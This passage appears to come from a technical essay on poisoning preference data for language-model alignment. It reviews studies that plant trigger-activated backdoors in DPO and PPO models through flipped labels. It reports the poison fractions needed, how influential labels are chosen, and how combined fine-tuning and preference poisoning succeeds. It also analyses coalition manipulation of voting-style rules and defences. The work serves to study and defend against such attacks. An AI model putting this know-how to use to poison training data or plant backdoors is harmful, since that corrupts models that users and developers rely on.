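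A defender can use the same calculation. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defence that deletes the comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, without trying to identify which labels are false. The main test used 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped. When the attack targeted the most influential comparisons, deleting them cut the KL divergence from the honestly trained policy from 0.155 to 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the undefended policy had moved by at most about 0.56 in L1 distance on average (own calculation).

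The defence was much less effective against Yang and colleagues' targeted attack. Regularised DPO had a divergence of 0.130 without deletion and 0.118 with it. In tests with smaller attacks, losing honest data sometimes did more harm than the false labels. A developer who expects 1 percent of labels to be false therefore can't assume that a defence tested at 30 percent will help.

### Half a percent against four percent

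Most experiments on full language models plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted one through the reward-model pipeline. Later papers usually compare their results with that experiment.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough for an attack on DPO to succeed, whereas an attack on PPO needed at least 4 percent. They did not run PPO, and the 4 percent figure comes from Rando and Tramèr. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, so 0.5 percent is about 212 comparisons.

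They also chose which labels to flip, using a model they had first trained on the clean data. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Labels flipped | Random, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Chosen, 2 epochs | Chosen, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
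| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, selected for their effect, worked about as well as flipping 4 percent at random. With random flips, attacking DPO took about as much poisoned data as earlier work found for PPO. The headline eightfold difference therefore comes from selecting the labels well. It may still reflect a real weakness of DPO, since Rando and Tramèr found that selecting comparisons with large reward differences did not make attacks on PPO more effective.

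Choosing labels this way requires access to the data and to a similar model. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent with each other. An attacker who chose labels using the wrong model might do little better than one who chose them at random. The attacks were also more effective at a lower β, which lets the policy move further from the starting model.

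Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, running both DPO and PPO on the harmlessness data with randomly chosen flips. They also poisoned the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They measured success as the share of triggered harmful requests that the final model complied with.

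| Method | Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| DPO | 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| DPO | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| DPO | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| PPO | 0 | 5% | near 0% |

These results support the view that DPO is easier to poison, even without carefully chosen labels, but how much easier is uncertain. According to the figure caption, the experiments with different mixes of poison used Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of four models, which the text describes as entirely resistant under PPO. The larger models may therefore be less resistant than the last row suggests.

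Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data was more effective than poisoning either alone. Under PPO, poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples and 5 percent of the preference labels produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. When the preference data was clean, both training methods reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to nearly zero, but false preference labels could reactivate it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the risk.

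Their total budgets add percentages of different data sets, so equal totals can represent different numbers of false items. The DPO attack with 0.5 percent in fine-tuning and 1 percent in the preference data used about 22 refusal examples and 425 comparisons. The attack with 1.5 percent in the preference data alone used about 638 comparisons, so the split attack succeeded more often with fewer false items in total (own calculation).

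A model can also learn a false preference without often acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on HH-RLHF in which 10 percent of the comparisons rewarded a negative attitude to AI. After one epoch, a Pythia model preferred the attacker's response in 98.7 percent of the poisoned training comparisons, up from 6.5 percent, and a Qwen model in 99.6 percent, up from 1.3 percent. On new prompts, the attack's success rate rose only to a limited extent. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to make one response more probable relative to another, which need not make the preferred response likely. An experiment that checks only which responses a model ranks higher could therefore overstate how much its answers have changed.

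### Errors that nobody planned

Models can tolerate random errors in a much larger share of their training data than a planned attack needs to corrupt. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with half of their labels replaced by arbitrary ones still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two tests of reward-model accuracy. When all the labels were arbitrary, the scores fell to 0.532 and 0.452.

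Systematic shifts in the labels, which imitate annotators with a miscalibrated scale, barely changed the scores.

Label flips that favour one kind of response can cause more trouble than random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that favour shorter responses on Pythia-2.8B. When at least 20 percent of the labels had this length bias, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. A defence that works against careless annotators may therefore fail against a coalition whose false labels all favour the same kind of response.

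### Why these are not voting thresholds

In the earlier example of a 520–480 majority, an attacker had to flip 2.1 percent of the labels on the pair. A backdoor that needs 0.5 percent is not necessarily a stronger attack, because the two percentages measure different things. Honest data normally contains no prompts with the trigger, so false labels make up 100 percent of the labels on those prompts and the attacker has no majority to overturn. The 0.5 percent reflects only how many examples the network needs to learn that the trigger matters.

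Attacks without a trigger have to compete with honest labels, and they needed much more poison. With Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping a chosen 25 percent of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 percent. Flipping a random half of the labels reduces every margin to zero on average, so no training method could learn the honest preferences (own calculation). The 25 percent figure is more relevant to a coalition of annotators than the 0.5 percent figure, since annotators who only choose between two responses can't insert a trigger. They could if the platform also let them write the prompts.

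But even the 25 percent figure isn't a voting threshold, because a voting threshold applies to one prompt with many labels and assumes that labels on other prompts have no effect. Most pairs in such data have only one label, so one flip reverses the whole recorded vote. The models also generalise across prompts, and the experimenters test them on prompts other than those they were trained on. Pathmanathan and colleagues used 200 test prompts, and any change in the answers to them came from what the model had learned from other prompts.

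Training length also changes the result. In the table of harmfulness ratings, 0.5 percent of chosen labels had almost no effect after two epochs but a large one after five. An exact maximal lottery doesn't depend on training length, because the same labels always give the same margins.

### The missing experiment on Nash policies

Literature searches in October 2026 found no experiment that poisoned the training labels of a Nash or self-play policy, though such work may exist. The percentages above come from other training methods and can't be assumed to apply to these policies.

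Existing experiments on Nash policies address different questions. Munos and colleagues tested their algorithm, Nash-MD, on summaries from the TL;DR data set, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* applies a newer method, Nash Prox, to language models. The closest evidence on robustness comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who also tested their hedged policy on TL;DR. Separate language models acting as judges preferred it to a Nash-MD policy in five of six set-ups. This shows that hedging can help when the evaluation preferences differ from the training preferences, but not how many false training labels either policy can withstand.

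To poison a self-play policy, an attacker might have to put false labels in the data used to train its preference model, and those labels could then affect every policy that developers train with that model (own deduction). In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a policy plays against its previous version, and, as *S-SPPO* (2026) explains, training adjusts the policy's probabilities to match estimated win rates. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the original SPPO experiments used an existing preference model, PairRM.

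A matched experiment would use the same data and the same false labels for both methods (own proposal):

- Fit a reward model and a preference model to the same poisoned comparisons, starting from the same network.
- Train one policy with PPO and another with Nash-MD or Nash Prox, both from the same starting model. A DPO policy would connect the results to earlier work.
- Choose the penalty weights so that the policies perform equally well when all labels are honest.
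- Repeat the training with increasing shares of false labels, both with and without a trigger, and with equal numbers of random flips as a control.
- Measure how often each policy gives the attacker's answer, and have trusted annotators compare its answers with those of the honestly trained policy.

Testing a burying coalition would also require data in which many annotators compare the same pairs of responses, because one label per pair cannot show whether the honest majorities form a cycle or how close they are to a tie.

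The formulas for regularised policies suggest what the backdoor part of the experiment might find. Suppose a triggered prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives the harmful one once in 1,000 times, and both the reward model and the preference model predict that 99 percent of annotators prefer it. With penalty weights of 0.1 for the Nash policy and 0.4 for the reward-trained policy, the two are about equally sensitive to annotators' preferences when those are close to evenly split. The reward-trained policy then gives the harmful answer with probability 0.99, and the Nash policy with probability 0.12.

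This advantage disappears if the attacker has also poisoned the fine-tuning data. If the starting model gives the harmful answer one time in ten, the Nash policy gives it with probability 0.94. If both penalty weights are halved, the Nash policy gives the harmful answer with probability 0.95 even when the starting model gives it only once in 1,000 times (own calculations). An experiment with a single penalty weight and a clean starting model could therefore make Nash learning look much safer than it is.

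## How often small coalitions succeed in models and simulations

An attacker needs fewer false labels when the leads between responses are small, so how often a small coalition could succeed depends on how often leads are small. The voting examples so far don't show how common small leads are, because their leads were picked to illustrate a point. Voting theorists usually estimate this by assuming a random electorate, but Kim and colleagues started from real rankings of films.

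### Why random leads are small

The most common model of a random electorate is the impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking and every ranking is equally likely. For any two responses a and b, each voter is therefore equally likely to add one vote to a's lead over b or subtract one. With n voters, the lead has a standard deviation of √n votes and an average absolute size of about 0.8√n (own calculation).

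With 1,000 voters, the lead is about 25 votes, or a margin of 0.025. With a million voters, it is about 800 votes, or a margin of 0.0008. As the number of voters n increases, the lead grows in votes, but the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A coalition on the order of √n voters can therefore often overturn the lead, and in a large electorate such a coalition is a tiny share of the voters.

Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, find the same pattern for rules that give points for each position in a ranking, as Borda does. The candidates' scores grow in proportion to n but differ only by order √n. Pritchard and Wilson acknowledge that critics consider the model unrealistic, because it favours no candidate and produces majority cycles more often than realistic electorates do. They chose it because narrow leads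 make manipulation easier, so the model's coalition sizes are pessimistic estimates for most real populations.

### Electorates with a real lead

If 52 percent of a population prefers a to b, a's expected lead among n votes is 0.04n. An attacker then has to flip about 2 percent of the labels on that pair to erase the lead, regardless of n. In an impartial culture over three responses, the smallest lead of a Condorcet winner averages about 0.55√n votes. The table shows how many flips would bring the winner level with its closest rival in each case (own calculations).

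| Annotators | Average flips, impartial culture | Flips, 52–48 majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 277 | 20,000 |

The two columns are close at first because random variation hides a small true lead. A true margin of d exceeds the typical random variation only when a pair has more than 1/d² labels, or 625 for a 52–48 majority and 25 for a 60–40 one (own calculation). A developer who collects 100 labels per pair therefore can't assume that a narrow majority is safer than an even split.

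Kim and colleagues also use a random model in which evaluators tend to favour the same responses. Each response has a quality drawn from a normal distribution, and each of 1,000 evaluators ranks the responses by quality plus personal noise with the same spread. If two responses differ in quality by half a standard deviation, about 64 percent of evaluators prefer the better one, so an attacker has to flip about 14 percent of the labels, whatever the size of the electorate (own calculation). With 20 responses, the largest group of evaluators with the same favourite averages about a quarter of the population, compared with close to 5 percent in a large impartial culture.

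### Coalitions against Borda scores

Results about the Borda rule also apply to a reward model under the ideal conditions described earlier. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, calculate how many voters it takes to replace the winner with a candidate whom they all prefer. For three responses in an impartial culture, the argument has three steps, with scores counted in pairwise wins:

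1. The winner leads the runner-up by 0.846√n wins on average.
2. One voter who prefers the runner-up can reduce this gap by at most one win, either by moving the winner from second place to last or by moving the runner-up from second place to first. The coalition therefore needs about 0.846√n members.
3. About a sixth of all voters hold each ranking, so a large electorate almost always contains enough suitable members.

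For 1,000 voters, the average is 26.8. The table gives averages for longer lists and for plurality voting, which counts only first choices (own calculations using Pritchard and Slinko's constants).

| Responses | Borda, 1,000 voters | Plurality, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Borda is much easier to manipulate with longer lists of responses, as in the earlier example with eight poor responses. With ten responses, fewer than 1 percent of the voters are enough to manipulate it on average.

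The size of the smallest successful coalition varies widely around these averages. Pritchard and Wilson work out its full distribution. For Borda with three candidates, this size divided by √n behaves like the gap between the largest and second-largest of three independent standard normal variables. Five voters are therefore enough in about 13 percent of electorates of 1,000 (own calculation).

Pritchard and Wilson also show that the runner-up essentially only has to catch up with the winner and reach the average score. In the earlier near-tie among three groups, t's supporters couldn't push its score above the average. A coalition in an impartial culture can do so by recruiting people who like a third response best but prefer t to the winner, and having them rank t first.

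A simulation by Chamberlin, which Pritchard and Slinko discuss, gave a smaller average for Borda, 15.4 voters out of 1,000. Chamberlin averaged only over the about 30 percent of electorates in which a coalition could manipulate all four rules he tested. Pritchard and Slinko suggest that these electorates may be easier to manipulate than most.

All these calculations assume that nobody outside the coalition responds strategically. They also assume that the coalition can find and recruit the right people, which is harder on a labelling platform that hides annotators from one another.

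### Partly adversarial data

Xia extends the analysis to many more voting rules and to coalitions of any size. For a large electorate of n voters in an impartial culture, the probability that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate the result is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n, and of order 1 beyond that. For a single voter under rules such as Borda, the best earlier lower and upper bounds on this probability were 1/n⁶⁷ and 1/√n, up to constant factors.

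The theorem also covers more than the impartial culture, because Xia generates the votes in three steps:

1. An adversary picks a probability distribution over rankings for each voter from a permitted set.
2. Each voter's ranking is drawn at random from that voter's distribution.
3. A second adversary sees all the rankings and changes up to a share ψ of them.

The coalition then tries to influence the result. The two adversaries don't represent real people and are used only to find the worst case. For example, suppose the permitted distributions give each annotator either a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance of preferring a to b. The first adversary can assign half of the annotators to each distribution, which makes the expected lead zero even though no individual annotator is equally likely to prefer a or b (own example).

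If ψ is 0, the probability is again of order B/√n for many common rules and a large class of permitted sets. Under other conditions in Xia's more general theorem, the probability can stay exponentially small until B is comparable to n, as expected when every permitted distribution gives the same response a clear lead.

If ψ is above 0, the probability in the near-tie cases no longer shrinks with n, even for a single manipulator. With a million voters, 1 percent contamination is 10,000 votes, while a typical random lead is 800, so the second adversary can bring the leading candidates close enough for one more vote to decide between them (own calculation). A guarantee that relies on close results being rare therefore fails if an attacker can also poison a fixed percentage of the data.

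Small coalitions are much more likely to be able to promote a close rival than a response that most people reject. Xia considers coalitions that want to make the candidate with the lowest score win. Under most rules that give points for positions, their probability of success is of order (B/√n) to the power m − 1 when there are m candidates. If B is a tenth of √n, this factor is 0.1 for an ordinary manipulation, but 0.01 for promoting the lowest-scoring of three candidates and one in a billion for the lowest-scoring of ten (own calculation).

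### What changes for a lottery

None of these results covers randomised rules. Pritchard, Slinko and Wilson study scoring rules, and Xia studies rules that always pick a single winner. Xia's upper bound also requires the outcome to depend only on the signs of a fixed set of vote totals, but the probabilities of a maximal lottery inside a majority cycle depend on the sizes of the margins.

The same approach still shows how often a few annotators could unseat a Condorcet winner. B annotators can change any lead by at most 2B votes. In a large impartial culture with n annotators and three responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists and its smallest lead is below 2B is about 2.4·B/√n when B is much smaller than √n. For five annotators out of 10,000, that is 12 percent (own calculation).

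Burying the winner also takes a coalition of order √n. Suppose 1,001 annotators compare three responses, and a beats t, a beats b, and t beats b by 25 votes each, a typical lead for an electorate of this size. If 38 of the annotators who rank t over a over b bury a below b, t's probability rises from 0 to just over 0.5. If all of the roughly 167 annotators with that ranking do so, t's probability rises to 0.86. With a hundred times as many annotators, typical leads are ten times as large, so a coalition of about 377, or 0.4 percent of annotators, would be enough to give t a probability of one half (own calculations).

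In a large impartial culture, three responses form a majority cycle about 8.8 percent of the time. When they do, a single annotator can almost always gain by swapping her top two responses, as in the earlier cycle of 100 annotators. If 1,001 annotators produce a cycle with leads of 25 votes, the swap moves about 0.018 of the probability from her last choice to the other two, compared with only 0.0018 for 100,001 annotators and leads of 251 votes. Manipulation by one voter becomes rarer as the electorate grows under single-winner rules such as Borda, but under a maximal lottery the chance that someone can gain stays at 8.8 percent or more, while the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n annotators (own calculations).

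The closest published comparison is *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, by Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson. They calculate exactly how often some coalition can manipulate small elections with three candidates under several rules, including Borda and Copeland. They break ties at random, so some outcomes are lotteries. They count a voter as preferring a new lottery only if it raises her expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

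These studies use the impartial culture and the impartial anonymous culture. In the second model, voters with the same ranking form a group, and every combination of group sizes is equally likely. In large electorates, leads under this model average about 31 percent of the voters (own calculation), so close results are much less common than under the impartial culture.

| Voters | Model | Manipulable under Borda | Manipulable under Copeland |
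|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impartial culture | 42% | 0% |
| 6 | Impartial culture | 42% | 34% |
| 5 | Impartial anonymous culture | 38% | 0% |
| 6 | Impartial anonymous culture | 35% | 19% |

Reyhani and colleagues note that with an odd number of voters and three candidates, no coalition can manipulate Copeland in this sense. In that case, Copeland gives the same result as the maximal lottery computed from only the signs of the margins. The zeros in the table therefore apply to that lottery, but not to the one Nash learning is meant to find. When the lottery uses the full margins, a single annotator can gain in almost every large electorate with a majority cycle, even by this strict definition (own deduction).

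The strict definition also excludes most burying attacks, because burying usually makes the coalition's least favourite response more likely as well. A study that counted gains for members with particular utilities would find many more manipulable populations under either lottery.

Reyhani and colleagues also measure how hard it is to find a coalition. In their model, an organiser knows how many voters hold each ranking but not who they are, so he interviews voters at random until those he has met include a coalition that can manipulate the result. With six voters in an impartial culture, the first person he interviews can manipulate alone 14 percent of the time under Borda and 8 percent under Copeland. This measure suits annotation better than the size of the smallest coalition, because an organiser on a labelling platform would rarely know other annotators' opinions in advance.

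### A simulation with film rankings

Kim and colleagues tested manipulation on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people from MovieLens, a film-ratings data set. In each of 50 runs, they sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons uniformly, or about 526 for each of the 190 pairs, and computed a policy that recommends a film. They compared a reward-based rule, the Nash rule and a rule of their own.

Each group in this simulation consists of everyone who ranks the same film first. One group at a time could change its rankings to maximise the probability that its favourite film was chosen, while everyone else ranked honestly. The gain is the increase in that probability, averaged over all the groups.

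The average gain was 0.0611 under the reward-based rule and 0.0124 under the Nash rule, about a fifth as much. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.0552 and 0.0166, about a third as much, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

The averages are easier to interpret when summed over the groups. Without regularisation, the reward-based rule gives one film probability 1, so apart from ties, a group gains either everything or nothing. If each of the 20 films is somebody's favourite, an average of 0.0611 means that about 1.2 groups per run could make their film win. Under the Nash rule, the gains of all 20 groups add up to only about 0.25 (own calculations). That total could come from one large gain in a few runs or small gains in many. A low average is therefore compatible with the earlier near-tie, in which a third of the annotators could push their favourite's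 probability almost to 1.

The film rankings are also far from an impartial culture. According to the earlier version of the paper, the average film won about 19 percent of comparisons against its strongest opponent, compared with nearly half in an impartial culture. Most groups' favourites therefore lost to some other film by a wide margin, which helps explain why few groups could gain. Gains could be larger on prompts where the candidate responses are nearly equal in quality.

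Several features of the design limit what the result says about attacks on a trained model:

- Members of a coalition have to share a favourite. People who like different films but all prefer a particular rival to the current winner can't cooperate, although such coalitions can be the smallest ones under Borda.
- The gain counts only the favourite's probability, so some of the measured gains under the Nash rule may not benefit the members.
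- Every member of the group takes part and the group knows everyone else's rankings, which is optimistic for a real coalition. The averages don't show how many members a successful lie needs.
- Nobody edits individual comparisons, so the result doesn't cover outsiders who flip labels.

Calculation errors could also affect the two rules differently. Finding a group's best lie under the Nash rule requires considering how each possible lie changes the margins on 190 pairs together, and if the search missed the best one, the reported gain is too low (own deduction).

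The simulation used a table of preferences, without a language model or a learned preference model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned language models in other experiments, but measured win rates and how closely the policy matched group sizes, not gains from lying. They left Nash learning out of those experiments because the algorithm does not support training on a fixed data set.

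## Rules that cap a coalition's influence

Kim and colleagues designed the third rule in their film simulation to limit what a group can get by misreporting, based on the group's size. It is meant to prevent results like the near-tie among three groups, where a third of the annotators could push their favourite's probability almost to 1 under a maximal lottery.

### A limit that grows with the group

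Let g be the share of annotators who honestly rank a response t first. They may report any rankings they like, while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule satisfies population-bounded manipulability if there is a constant c above 0 such that t's probability never exceeds

1 − c(1 − g).

This limit rises linearly with g and reaches 1 only when everybody ranks t first. With c = 1, a group can obtain at most its own share. With c = 1/2, a tenth of the annotators can obtain at most 0.55.

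No rule that always selects a Condorcet winner has this property (own argument):

- If 51 percent of the annotators rank t first, t beats every other response, so the rule gives it probability 1.
- The limit for this group is 1 − 0.49c, which is below 1 for every c above 0.

The 51 percent don't have to lie, because honest reports are among those they can submit. With only two responses, nobody can gain by lying under majority rule, since the only way to lie is to vote against the response one prefers. Majority rule still violates the property, because the property limits how over-represented a group can be, not its incentive to lie.

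The property also penalises compromise responses, because g counts only first-place rankings. Suppose 100 annotators compare 100 responses. One annotator ranks b first, and each of the other 99 ranks a different response first and b second. Response b beats every other response by 99 to 1, but with c = 1/2 its probability can't exceed 0.505 (own calculation).

The 51 percent example is an objection to majority rule itself, and developers may or may not share that objection. Giving 49 percent of annotators nothing looks unfair when the disagreement is about taste, but there is less reason to give the minority's answer nearly half the time when the disagreement is about which answer is correct. The near-tie is a more serious problem for maximal lotteries because the group's favourite had probability 0 until its supporters lied.

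A limit on the gain from lying would separate the two cases. Majority rule between two responses would satisfy any such limit, because the gain is zero. With three responses and no ties, a maximal lottery that uses only the signs of the margins would limit the gain to 1/3, since t's supporters can create a cycle but can't make t a Condorcet winner (own deduction). A rule can therefore follow majorities and still restrict manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Condorcet-consistent rules among the possible defences against strategic annotators, on the grounds that they are less manipulable than Borda-like averaging.

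### The worst-share rule

Kim and colleagues' rule has two steps:

1. For each response, find its lowest preference share against any other response. Call this its worst share.
2. Give each response a probability proportional to its worst share.

A response's worst share is an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first, because those people prefer it in every comparison. Pairwise data doesn't determine exactly how many people rank each response first, so the rule uses these upper limits instead.

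In the earlier population, 30 annotators rank a over t over b, 45 rank t over a over b, and 25 rank b over a over t. Response a wins 55 percent of comparisons against t and 75 percent against b, so its worst share is 0.55. If all 45 of t's supporters bury a below b, a wins only 30 percent against b (own calculations).

| Response | Worst share, honest | Probability, honest | Worst share after 45 lies | Probability after 45 lies |
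|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| t | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under this rule, the lies raise t's probability by 0.09. The same lies raised it from 0 to 0.40 under the maximal lottery, and 11 of them were enough to make t certain under the reward model. The first 20 lies have no effect under this rule because a's worst comparison is still the one against t. The rule is still not strategyproof. If members value t at 1 and b at 0, those who value a below about 0.64 benefit when all 45 lie.

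Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the property with c = 1/2, so a group's favourite never gets more than (1 + g)/2:

1. The group already votes for t in every comparison, so no lie can raise t's worst share.
2. Every other response keeps a worst share at least as large as the group that ranks it first. These groups add up to 1 − g, so the other worst shares do too, at least.
3. If t's worst share is h, its probability is therefore at most h/(h + 1 − g). Since h can't exceed 1, this is at most 1/(2 − g), which is never more than (1 + g)/2.

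In the table, the bound h/(h + 1 − g) is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55) = 0.45, which is exactly what the group achieves. The bound also implies that a group with less than half of the annotators can't push its favourite above one half if the favourite loses some comparison. If outsiders join the coalition and also rank t first, the limit (1 + g)/2 still applies, with g now including them (own deduction).

The rule also limits how far an outsider can move the policy by changing labels. If false labels shift every preference share by at most e, each response's worst share also changes by at most e, and the worst shares under honest labels add up to at least 1. With m responses, the policy therefore moves by at most 2me, whereas an unregularised maximal lottery can move by almost 2 however small e is (own derivation).

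However, a response's worst share depends on a single pair, which may have few labels. Kim and colleagues treat a pair that nobody has compared as an even split. If an attacker adds one false label to such a pair, the losing response's worst share falls to 0 and it disappears from the policy, unless the developer requires a minimum number of labels per pair (own deduction).

The rule is also vulnerable to copies. If 60 percent of annotators prefer a to b, the rule chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. If the attacker submits nine exact copies of b, each of the ten versions has a worst share of 0.4, and the probability of choosing one of them rises to 4/4.6 = 0.87. A maximal lottery would still always choose a (own calculation). The limit doesn't prevent this because it applies to each version separately.

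### What the cap costs

A policy that spreads its probability over several responses loses more often to the Condorcet winner. In the population of 100 above, the worst-share policy wins 0.432 of comparisons against a when everyone is honest, which is less than the 0.455 the maximal lottery wins after 45 people have lied. With the compromise b and 99 separate favourites, the worst-share rule gives b probability 0.5, and its policy wins about a quarter of comparisons against b (own calculations).

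In the film simulation, Kim and colleagues measured win rates against a policy that picks a film uniformly at random. The worst-share rule won 0.599 of comparisons, compared with 0.778 for the reward-based rule and 0.771 for the Nash rule. But it gave every group's favourite film a probability of at least 0.487 times the group's share, on average over the runs, while the lowest ratio of probability to share was 0 under the other two rules.

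Kim and colleagues also offer a softmax version, which multiplies each worst share u by exp(βu) before normalising. At β = 0 it is the original rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest worst share, which is the Condorcet winner when there is one. The table shows the results for the same 100 annotators, with the maximal lottery for comparison (own calculations).

| Rule | Probability of a, honest | Probability of t, honest | Probability of t after 45 lies | Honest policy's win rate against a |
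|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.432 |
| β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.442 |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.484 |
| β = 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.495 |
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.500 |

At β = 10, the coalition gains more than under the maximal lottery, and the honest policy also has a lower win rate. The softmax version still satisfies population-bounded manipulability at every finite β, with c = 1/(1 + exp(β)) (own derivation). At β = 10, this allows a group of 45 percent a probability of up to 0.99998. The size of c therefore matters much more than whether a rule has the property.

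The softmax version did better on the film data. At β = 1, its average gain from manipulation was 0.00089, about a fourteenth of the Nash rule's 0.0124, and it stayed below both other rules' gains up to β = 10. As β increased, the win rate rose to 0.778, the same as the reward-based rule's, while the lowest ratio of a favourite's probability to its group's share fell to 0.

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to name a favourite colour out of ten. They drew 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated evaluators and measured win rates against the untrained model.

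| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to group share |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| β = 0.0001 | 0.688 | 0.024 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.018 |
| β = 1 | 0.843 | 0.0003 |
| DPO | 0.857 | 0.0000 |

The trade-off goes in the expected direction, but the formula doesn't explain all of it. Raising β from 0 to 0.0001 changes the weights by at most 0.01 percent, so the exact policy would barely change, yet the trained model's win rate rose by seven percentage points. Some of that difference must come from the training (own deduction). In two further tests, with 52,000 general prompts and groups of 80 and 20 percent, β had little effect on the win rate, which stayed between 0.761 and 0.764 when the groups differed in the expertise they wanted and between 0.840 and 0.853 when they differed in the tone. These results therefore don't yet show that a trained policy would have the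 cap that the exact rule guarantees.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship follows one randomly chosen annotator, so each response's probability equals the share of annotators who rank it first. A group therefore can't raise its favourite's probability by lying. This is the strictest version of the cap, with c = 1.

It needs information that pairwise data lacks. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce the same preference shares:

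- In one, a third of the annotators rank a over b over c, a third rank b over a over c, and a third rank c over a over b.
- In the other, two thirds rank a over b over c and a third rank c over b over a.

In both populations, a beats b, a beats c, and b beats c, each by two to one. Random dictatorship gives each response probability 1/3 in one population, but in the other it gives 2/3 to a, 0 to b and 1/3 to c. A procedure that uses only the preference shares must give the same result in both populations, so it cannot reproduce random dictatorship. The worst-share rule gives 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c in both.

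The same lack of information limits every rule based on pairwise data. If all comparisons are even, there is no basis for treating one response differently from another, even though half of the annotators may rank a response first while the other half rank it last. Kim and colleagues conclude that no such rule can guarantee every group's favourite more than 2/m of the group's share, where m is the number of responses. With ten responses, the limit is a fifth of the group's share.

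A developer could avoid the problem by asking annotators to pick their favourite from a short list (own suggestion). Random dictatorship's neglect of compromise options is harder to fix. With 99 separate favourites and one shared second choice, it selects the shared choice with probability 0.01, and its output wins only 1.5 percent of comparisons against that choice (own calculation).

### Robust lotteries

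Khalaf and colleagues limit the damage from unreliable data by having the developer specify a set of plausible margin tables instead of just one. A robust lottery is the distribution over responses with the best guaranteed expected margin when an opponent may choose any response and any table in the set. If the set contains only one table, the result is a maximal lottery. A response still gets probability 1 if it ties or beats every other response in all the tables and beats each of them in at least one table.

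The version they compute uses a narrower set, in which each group of annotators has a fixed margin table and only the mix of groups can vary. A radius ρ limits how much of the population can move between groups, so ρ = 0.05 allows a shift of up to five percentage points. This version can also be found by linear programming.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the robust lottery on LMArena votes grouped by language. With ρ = 1, which allows any mix, the probability was split among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4 instead of all going to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On held-out votes, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the votes used to compute the lottery and on held-out votes also fell, from about six percentage points to two.

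These tests concern honest differences between groups, and a robust lottery can change sharply even when its guaranteed win rate barely changes. In the earlier example with 510 English-speaking and 490 Spanish-speaking annotators, recruiting 21 more Spanish speakers changed the maximal lottery from (1, 0, 0) to about (1/2, 0, 1/2). With ρ = 0.05, the same recruitment moves the robust lottery only from (0.96, 0.04, 0) to (0.95, 0.05, 0). But with 26 recruits it jumps to about (0.475, 0, 0.525), while its guaranteed win rate falls only from 0.488 to 0.485. With ρ = 1, the lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0) whatever the mix of annotators, but it wins only 40% of comparisons against the first model (own calculations).

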